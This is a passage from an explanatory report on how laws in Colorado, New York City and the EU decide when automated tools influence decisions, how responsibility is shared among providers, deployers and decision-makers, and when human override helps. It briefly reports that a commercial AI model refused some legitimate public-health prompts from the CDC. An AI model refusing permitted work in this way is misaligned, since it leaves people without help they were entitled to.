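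The threshold depends on what "de minimis" means. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed two definitions in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

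Suppose an employer gives an automated score 10% of the weight in a hiring decision, references 30% and an interview 60%. Standard 1 would cover the score, because 10% is more than trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the score isn't covered because the interview counted six times as much. That reading is better for employers but fits the statute's wording poorly, since "not de minimis" ordinarily means much less than "substantial".

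Both versions presume that an output such as a score or recommendation materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence. Standard 1 gives the example of a decision-maker who recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Standard 2 calls for an independent review, by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide, of substantial other information that supports the outcome. Standard 2's requirements closely resemble California's three-part test, so a business that keeps good records for one state will have much of what it needs for the other.

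An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw (2026). Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* sets out the views of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and so penalises accuracy. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked the state for stronger rules.

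Simple arithmetic supports the Chamber's objection. Suppose a recruiter and a tool each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Even if the recruiter never sees the tool's output, the two agree in 82% of cases, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. If each improves to 95%, they agree in about 90% of cases, although the tool still has no influence on the recruiter.

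A deployer could measure the tool's influence by hiding its output in a random sample of files and comparing how often recruiters' decisions match the tool's recommendation with and without the output visible. If they match 82% of the time when the output is hidden and 95% when it is visible, seeing the output changes at least 13 decisions in every 100. Only the deployer can run this test, which is a good reason to require it to produce the evidence. Without a presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove how the recruiter reached the decision.

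Standard 2 makes independence harder to verify. A judgment recorded before the output appears is strong evidence of independence and is hard to fake afterwards. A decision-maker can much more easily claim to have reviewed "substantial information" whenever the file contains some.

### New York City's weighting test

New York City has enforced a test of this kind the longest. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Employers that use such tools must have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

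The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. Colorado's test can give a different result. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a sample notice from an employer that weighted an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores, and treats this as a regulated use. New York's rules would normally not cover it, because the automated score does not outweigh the interview.

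A weight is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 49% and the interview score a weight of 51%, with both marked out of ten.

| Candidate | Tool | Interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 7.98 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.04 |

Suppose an employer ranks candidates by adding an interview mark to a tool's score, which has the smaller weight. If interviewers give nearly everyone a seven or an eight while the tool's scores range from one to ten, the tool's scores will largely determine the ranking. Candidate A could then win easily even though the interviewers preferred candidate B. A city enforcing the limit could argue that the tool had overruled the interviewers, and the employer would answer that it had merely added two marks.

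Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and few have publicly concluded that it does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit report uses no such tool, gives its tool too little weight for the law to apply, or is ignoring the law. The results in nearly all the published audits met a common rule of thumb for avoiding discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

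For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the audit system. They similarly found that the law had not clearly defined which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and staff on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Part of the problem was weak enforcement, which would hamper any test. But complaints were always likely to be rare, since a rejected candidate cannot see how much weight a score had.

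### What task the system performs

The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose and the tasks it performs, not by what happened in a particular decision. A system with a purpose listed in Annex III is high-risk unless its provider can show that one of four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. All four describe tasks that normally don't affect the substance of a decision. The European Commission explains them in its draft guidelines of May 2026, which are the source of most of these examples.

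| Exception | A system that could qualify | A system that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Proposes a substantially different result |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review | Compares finished benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
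| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Shows an official the legal provisions on a benefit | Recommends whether to grant this claim |

The exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their work performance, health or finances. The bank's credit score evaluates people's finances, so it stays high-risk even if the bank calls it preparatory. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgment about them.

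The exclusion can also apply when a system profiles someone other than the person affected by the decision. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from their company's usual hiring pattern. The tool might qualify under the third exception, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and remains high-risk.

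Human involvement has almost no effect on the classification. Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The human role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. This makes sense because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. If oversight made a system low-risk, a provider could avoid the other duties by meeting that one.

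The European Commission also tries to stop providers from dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a supplier sells one module that extracts qualifications from CVs and another that turns them into a score. The first might be procedural on its own, but if the two are configured to work together and jointly influence who gets a job, the draft treats them as one high-risk system.

Providers can apply this test before they sell a system, and customers cannot change the result by adding a person who merely confirms its outputs. The test has two weaknesses: it classes a ranking system as high-risk even if every recruiter ignores it, and it leaves out any system whose purpose is missing from Annex III, however closely people follow it. If a landlord rejects every tenant below a certain score, for example, the scoring system determines the outcome but may not be subject to high-risk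 duties. Providers also assess for themselves whether an exception applies, much as New York employers judge whether they are covered.

### One hiring tool under six tests

The differences are easiest to see with one product. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and an employer can set its hiring tool to work in any of four ways:

- It sorts the applications into folders by office location and flags incomplete forms.
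- It ranks all 400 by predicted performance, and the recruiter reads only the top 40.
- It recommends rejecting 300, and the recruiter reads every file before deciding.
- It sends 300 rejections by itself.

The table assumes that the employer is large enough for California's rules, which exempt smaller businesses, and uses Standard 2 for Colorado.

| Test | Sorts files | Ranks candidates | Recommends rejection | Rejects by itself |
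|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside | Probably covered for the 360 unread files | Outside if the recruiter really weighs each file | Covered |
| UK | Outside | Probably covered for the 360 | Outside if the recruiter's part is meaningful | Covered |
| California | Outside | Probably covered for the 360 | Outside if the recruiter passes all three parts | Covered |
| Colorado | Outside | Presumed covered | Presumed covered where the recruiter agrees | Covered |
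| New York City | Outside | Covered | Covered if the recommendation outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter | Covered |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

All six tests exclude the sorting and cover the automatic rejections. They also differ less on the ranking than one might expect, because nobody looks at the 360 people below the cut-off, so the ranking decides their outcome. If the recruiter read all 400 files in ranked order, the first three tests would probably no longer apply to the ranking.

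The tests differ mainly on recommendations, which many decision-support systems produce. Whether such a system falls under the limit depends on the recruiter under every test except the AI Act's. It can also depend on who built the tool. If an outside firm supplies the recommendations and the employer follows almost all of them, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that each recommendation could itself be a decision under Article 22.

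The consequences of being "covered" also differ between rows. Under the GDPR, the employer may not send the automatic rejections unless an exception applies. In Colorado, it may send them if it gives notice beforehand, explains the tool's role within 30 days and offers certain rights to correction and review. In New York, it needs a current bias audit.

### Token reviewers and ordinary software

A test that covers only solely automated decisions makes it profitable to add a person who does very little. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a year, pays loan officers €30 an hour and would spend €100,000 a year on meeting the rules for solely automated decisions. Having an officer spend four minutes on each file would cost €20,000 a year, while a proper half-hour review would cost €150,000. The bank will choose the four-minute check unless the regulator can distinguish it from a proper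 review, in which case the cheapest lawful choice is to follow the rules for solely automated decisions.

Adding "meaningful" to the test therefore helps only if someone checks. California's three parts give an inspector definite things to look for, such as training records and the time spent on each file, but the inspector must still judge how much analysis is enough.

A broad test, by contrast, covers too much. Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology includes anything that processes personal data and computes an output used to guide or assist a decision about someone. This would cover pocket calculators, so the Colorado General Assembly had to exclude them by name, along with databases, spell-checkers, spam filters and many spreadsheets. Each exclusion also needs a boundary. The spreadsheet exclusion, for example, applies only if the spreadsheet requires human analysis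 and uses no machine learning.

Those boundaries give organizations a reason to redesign their systems to fall outside them. Crenshaw asks Colorado to confirm that the law does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because they exercise no discretion. This exemption is reasonable for a scholarship that requires a certain grade. It would also cover the bank's points table, which exercises no discretion either but takes the place of a statistical model.

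Broad coverage can also make the required notices less effective. If every letter from a bank, landlord or employer mentions an automated tool, people will stop reading the notice, including the few for whom the tool decided the outcome.

A legislature can reduce both problems by matching the breadth of the test to the burden of the rule it triggers. A near-ban like Article 22 needs a narrow test because it would do a lot of damage if it applied to every spreadsheet. A duty to tell people that a score affected their application costs much less per decision, so Colorado can reasonably impose it on a wider range of tools. New York requires a yearly independent audit, but employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test, and they can avoid it by cutting a score's weight from 51% to 49%.

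## Dividing responsibility among providers, deployers and decision-makers

Even when a rule clearly covers a system, someone has to follow it, and several organisations usually help to produce a single score. Each knows something the others do not, so a limit that one of them sets can be lost before the score reaches the decision-maker.

### One score and five parties

A nurse who moved to the country 14 months ago applies to the bank for a €9,000 loan. The bank limits use of the credit score to adults with at least two years of credit history, so the score should not be used for this decision. The software calculates one anyway. The loan officer, who has four minutes for the file, sees "23%, refuse" on the screen and confirms the refusal.

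| Party | What it knows | What it could have done | How the limit got lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau, which supplies the payment records | The nurse's first record is 14 months old | Mark short histories clearly | It has never seen the bank's limit |
| Provider of the model | The model is unreliable for short histories | Return no score for these people | It returns a score with a warning code, which customers can ignore |
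| Integrator, which connects the score to the bank's screens | The output includes a warning code | Hide the score whenever the code appears | The bank's order did not mention the code, so the integrator left it out |
| Bank | Its own limit | Try the screen with test applicants before launch | It assumed that the software enforced the limit |
| Loan officer | The nurse's file | Read the file and ignore the score | The screen shows nothing unusual |

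The chain is longer in practice, because people make choices at each of these stages. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes decision support as a series of "largely unspecified human decisions", from whether to use a system at all, through the choice and preparation of data, to what an organisation does with the output. Any of these choices can narrow the group of people for whom the score works, and whoever makes the choice may not record it.

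Losses also add up when everyone is fairly careful. If warnings pass through four handovers and 10% are lost at each, only about 66% (0.9⁴) reach the loan officer.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here, an officer might need two minutes per file to check the length of the credit history by hand. At €30 an hour, checking 10,000 applications a year costs €10,000. If the integrator can block the score automatically for a single payment of €5,000, it should build the block. But the integrator will do so only if the bank asks, so the bank must be responsible for asking.

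### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for an outcome when many people contribute to it, which he called the problem of many hands. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, who often knew nothing about the matter, or blaming the whole organisation, which lets each person in it escape responsibility.

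Everyone in the nurse's case has an excuse, and most are true. The bureau supplied accurate records, the provider warned its customers, the integrator delivered what the bank ordered, the bank had a sensible limit, and the officer followed what the screen showed. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software and added that people can also blame the computer.

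The usual remedy is to assign tasks before anything goes wrong. If the bank's contract had required the integrator to hide scores that carry a warning code, the nurse's adviser would only need to ask whether the integrator had done so. Assigning tasks will not cover every failure, because the parties can overlook a task when they write the contract, but it makes it much harder to excuse a missed check by claiming to have thought someone else was responsible for it.

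### The moral crumple zone

The last person in the chain often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming a human operator who had little control protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them.

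An operator can still be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Although the driver was partly at fault, Elish's idea raises the question of why only the driver faced a criminal charge.

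The loan officer's responsibility depends on what the bank let the officer see and do. An officer who clicked past a red warning about short credit histories deserves some blame for refusing the nurse a loan. An officer who saw only "23%, refuse" had no reason to suspect a problem. If the bank records that case as "officer failed to apply limit", it will probably make the same mistake with the next newcomer.

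### What the AI Act asks of each party

The EU's AI Act divides most of the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that set out the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and what people need to do to oversee it. Article 26 then gives deployers several duties:

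- use the system according to the instructions;
- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months;
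- tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them.

The act gives the loan officer no duties of their own. If the officer lacked the time or training to notice a problem, the bank has failed to provide proper oversight. This gives the officer some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, though it does not stop the bank from disciplining them.

In the nurse's case, the provider could cite its manual, and the bank would be in breach for not following the instructions. That seems fair, since the bank chose the screen. But the provider could have prevented the refusal with one line of code that returned no score, so a regulator might also ask whether a warning was enough.

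The integrator fits the scheme less well. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools or services for it, but this seems aimed at the provider's own suppliers. It may not cover a firm that the bank hires to connect a finished system to its screens. If it doesn't, the bank has to write the integrator's duties into its own contract with the firm.

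### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 also moves responsibility when someone changes a system. The European Commission, in its draft guidelines of May 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party can take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The bank would do this if it sold the score to smaller lenders as its own product. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
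- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. Retraining the credit model on different data could count.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company would do this if it took a general chat assistant that was not sold for recruitment and set it up to rank job applicants.

The new provider has to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies. This is a heavy burden for a company that only wrote a few instructions for a chat assistant, and it is heavier if the original provider excluded high-risk uses and so does not have to share its documentation. The rule discourages casual changes of purpose, but only if the manager who makes the change knows about the rule.

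The act does not clearly cover a move from one high-risk use to another. Suppose the bank's personnel department starts using the credit score to screen job applicants. Both uses are high-risk, so the rule about systems that were *not* high-risk does not apply. The act's definition of a substantial modification includes some changes that alter the assessed purpose, but it refers to a change to the system, and the department has not changed the software. The bank would plainly be breaking the provider's instructions, but it is less clear that it would have to test the score for hiring, as a provider of hiring software would. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

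### Linked systems and agents

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several systems work together. The European Commission's draft treats linked CV modules as one high-risk system, and the same reasoning should apply to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. An employer could have one agent collect an applicant's published work, a second summarise it and a third draft a recommendation to reject or interview. Three companies may have supplied the agents without knowing about one another. A regulator that looked at each agent alone might see a search tool, a summariser and a writing aid, and miss that together they assess job applicants.

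Assessing the chain as a whole determines whether the rules apply, but not who has to comply. The firm that configured the three agents is the natural candidate, because it chose the purpose and is the only one that can test the combination. This works less well if an agent picks its own tools as it runs, since nobody has chosen the chain in advance. In that case, the employer can at least restrict the agent to approved tools and record which ones it called.

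### Limits set by contract

Providers often set their own limits through a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept with the contract. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download can instead attach a responsible-AI licence. For example, the licence that the BigScience research project wrote in 2022 for its language model BLOOM forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the same restrictions.

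Contracts have advantages over legislation. A provider can write a limit in a week, apply it in every country and base it on failures it has seen in testing. But someone has to notice a breach before the limit can be enforced. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can look for forbidden uses, though this gives its customers less privacy. If a customer downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the provider usually learns of a breach only from a journalist, an employee or a court case.

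The remedies are weak as well. A provider can end the contract or refuse to sell the next version. It can also sue, but it may struggle to prove any loss of its own. If a landlord breaks a model's licence by rejecting tenants automatically, the tenants suffer the harm, but in most legal systems they cannot enforce a contract they are not party to. Since 1999, English law has allowed contracts to give outsiders this right, so a provider that wanted to protect affected people could include it, though it would probably lose some customers.

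### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on the use of its language model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

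In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that the government decides how to fight and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Each side had a point, since the provider knows best how its model fails, but the department has to answer for the operation and may need to act without asking a company first.

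Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ban on the two uses was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it would have had to learn of any breach from someone else. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

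Technical enforcement has drawbacks too. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, although the agency presumably had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but a contractual limit would not have interrupted the agency's work.

Two courts have ruled on the government's response, under different laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. It held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond the statute. The court also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

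On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use an old version forever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product, and warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

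The courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot change a model that the department already runs, but it can build different behaviour into the next one. The judges disagreed about whether that ability, together with Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms, amounts to a security risk.

The appeals ruling lets the department bar Claude from defence work and keep removing it from the department's own systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought a rehearing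 likely, but the court had not announced one by 20 November.

Whichever side wins, the department can buy from a provider that accepts all lawful uses. A limit meant to apply to every model the military buys therefore has to come from legislation or the military's own rules.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are also deciding how far a provider is liable for what its customers do with its software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for handling job applications, instead of the employers that used it. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

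US employment law mainly regulates employers, but it also covers their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was such an agent. Workday could be liable for how its software screened applicants if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed over their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. A supplier of ordinary spreadsheets would not be liable, because the employer would still be doing the sorting.

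If only employers were liable, a provider could sell a biased tool to thousands of them, and each could say that it did not know how the tool worked. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in the SCHUFA case by treating the score itself as the decision. An employer might also try to blame the software, and some legislatures have ruled out that defence. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

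In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss a further set of claims in June 2026. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it could instead expose the California company to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

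On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the lawsuit concerns three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

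This defence relies on the problem of many hands, and it is partly convincing. If one employer used a feature to rank applicants and another had it switched off, their applicants were not treated the same. But applicants cannot see an employer's settings, so they can hardly prove which feature affected them until Workday and its customers hand over their records. Having to sue separately would also deter most of them. If a statistical study of the software costs $300,000, 15,000 claimants could split the bill for $20 each, but a person suing alone would have to pay all of it.

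Mills reports that the hearing on breaking up the age group is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent. So far, the case establishes only that a provider cannot count on getting such a claim dismissed at the outset by arguing that its customers made the decisions.

### The Maven system and the strike on Minab

Disputes about responsibility are harder to settle when the evidence is secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The US military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that analyses data to help choose targets and reportedly included Claude.

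| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children | A UN mission, which counted 157 deaths, and news investigations | Established, though the counts differ |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | Bloomberg | Reported, with no official confirmation |
| Old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed | Officials involved in a Pentagon review, speaking to Bloomberg | Reported, but the review is unpublished |
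| A person made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired US general | An opinion, not a finding |
| No evidence shows that the software was at fault | Palantir | The company's own statement |
| Claude may or may not have played a role | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who does not know | Unknown |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) contains the UN figure, the report about Maven's recommendation and Petraeus's view. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon review, but its headline overstates the evidence, since the officials listed AI as one cause among several. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports Palantir's position, and Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran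 school* (2026) reports Amodei's.

Even if Petraeus is right that a person approved the strike, several others may also be responsible. Someone failed to update the images, if the reports are correct. Someone decided how much checking a recommendation needed, and someone cut the staff who might have done it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. With two teams, it would have been under three minutes. Without knowing how many people checked targets and what they could see, nobody outside the military can tell whether the person who approved the strike was careless or was in a moral crumple zone.

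The reports are also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, an out-of-date target list, which can lead to the same mistake without any AI. Armies have bombed the wrong buildings before because of old maps. Any published inquiry would need to establish whether Maven merely repeated an old error or made it harder to catch.

Anthropic's contractual limits would probably not have made a difference. They prohibited lethal *autonomous* warfare, and a strike that a person approves is not obviously autonomous, even if that person reviewed it only briefly. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role fits the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the department uses its model. Without that visibility, a provider cannot prevent misuse or show that its product was not at fault.

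### A responsibility table for the deployer

A deployer can prevent some of this confusion by writing down who does what before it switches a system on. The table below is a version for the bank, with the last column left blank for the bank to fill in.

| Task | Who can do it | Evidence to keep | If it fails | Name and deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep payment records accurate | Credit bureau | Monthly list of corrections | The bank rescores affected applicants | |
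| State which applicants the model suits | Provider | Test results by length of credit history | The provider stops scoring that group | |
| Hide the score for everyone else | Integrator | Results for test applicants, including one with 14 months of history | Officers decide without the score | |
| Approve any new use | Head of credit | Each request and the answer | The head of credit withdraws access | |
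| Compare actual use with the limit | Internal audit | Quarterly sample of access logs | Audit reports to the board | |
| Decide on the application | Loan officer | The reason, and how long the file was open | A second officer decides again | |
| Tell the applicant and handle complaints | Customer service | The letter and any reply | The case goes to the head of credit | |

Each row needs one named person. Where another company does the work, as in the first three rows, this should be the bank employee who manages the contract, because the bank can hardly discipline a supplier's employee. The bank should also check that the contract gives this person access to the evidence in the third column. If a provider refuses to share its test results, the bank can't complete the second row and has a good reason to buy from someone else.

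Before launch, the bank can test the table with an invented applicant like the nurse, asking each named person what they would see and what they could stop. If the head of credit says the software surely blocks short histories, someone should check the loan screen.

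## Giving a person the power to override the system

A loan officer is usually the last person who can stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the applicant. The officer might notice that the system has the wrong data, or know something that isn't in the data, for example that the applicant was in hospital when they missed a payment. The power to override also keeps someone answerable for the decision, since a person who could have said no cannot blame it entirely on the software.

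These purposes require different people, because someone with the real authority needed for answerability may be no better at spotting errors than the system is.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act deals with override in Article 14, which will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

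- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 9%. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake.

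Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. It treats automation bias mainly as something to be aware of, although Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider of a credit score can put a warning on the screen, but the bank can limit its officers to four minutes per file.

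### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose a share *e* of a system's yes-or-no recommendations is wrong. People override the wrong ones at rate *a* and the right ones at rate *b*. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation fixes it and overriding a right one spoils it, so the share of wrong decisions becomes

e − a × e + b × (1 − e)

This is lower than *e* only if

a × e > b × (1 − e)

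When 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a person with the power to override them reduces errors only by overriding wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of right ones. Suppose a loan officer overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, a ratio of eight to one. In 1,000 files, the officer fixes 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 good recommendations, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 105.

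| Recommendations that are wrong | *a* must be more than | Errors per 1,000 without the officer | Errors per 1,000 with the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × *b* | 300 | 215 |
| 20% | 4 × *b* | 200 | 160 |
| 10% | 9 × *b* | 100 | 105 |
| 5% | 19 × *b* | 50 | 78 |
| 2% | 49 × *b* | 20 | 61 |

A bank officer whose overrides improved a poor system's decisions can do harm by overriding a better system, even if the officer is as skilled as before. A bank that upgrades its model should check whether overrides still help.

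The condition requires more than half of all overrides to be right, which makes sense only if both kinds of error cost the same. For the bank, a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. An officer who approved applicants at random from those scoring 23% would be right about 77% of the time but would still lose the bank an average of €610 per loan. Overriding a refusal therefore pays only if the officer is right more than six times in seven, while turning an approval into a refusal pays if the officer is right more than one time in seven.

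### Policies that assume good overseers

Legislators have mostly assumed that people can meet this condition. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for oversight that is "meaningful". Few cited evidence on whether oversight works, and those that did mostly expressed doubts.

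Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people often fail to catch a system's mistakes. Police in London who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. In some experiments, explanations of a system's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation researchers have also known since the 1980s about the structural problem that organisations usually adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its output.

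Green's more serious charge is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service called its algorithm for sorting job seekers objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consult COMPAS provided that they would have passed the same sentence without it. Under that condition, the score can't improve sentencing because it can't change any sentence.

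Green concludes that an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm it does not trust without frequent overrides. This is convincing for Detroit, because a detective cannot make up for a system that is nearly always wrong. It is less convincing for a credit score that works well for most people, because no redesign would make the score account for every hospital stay. Field studies of what people can do also have more mixed results than Green's general conclusion suggests.

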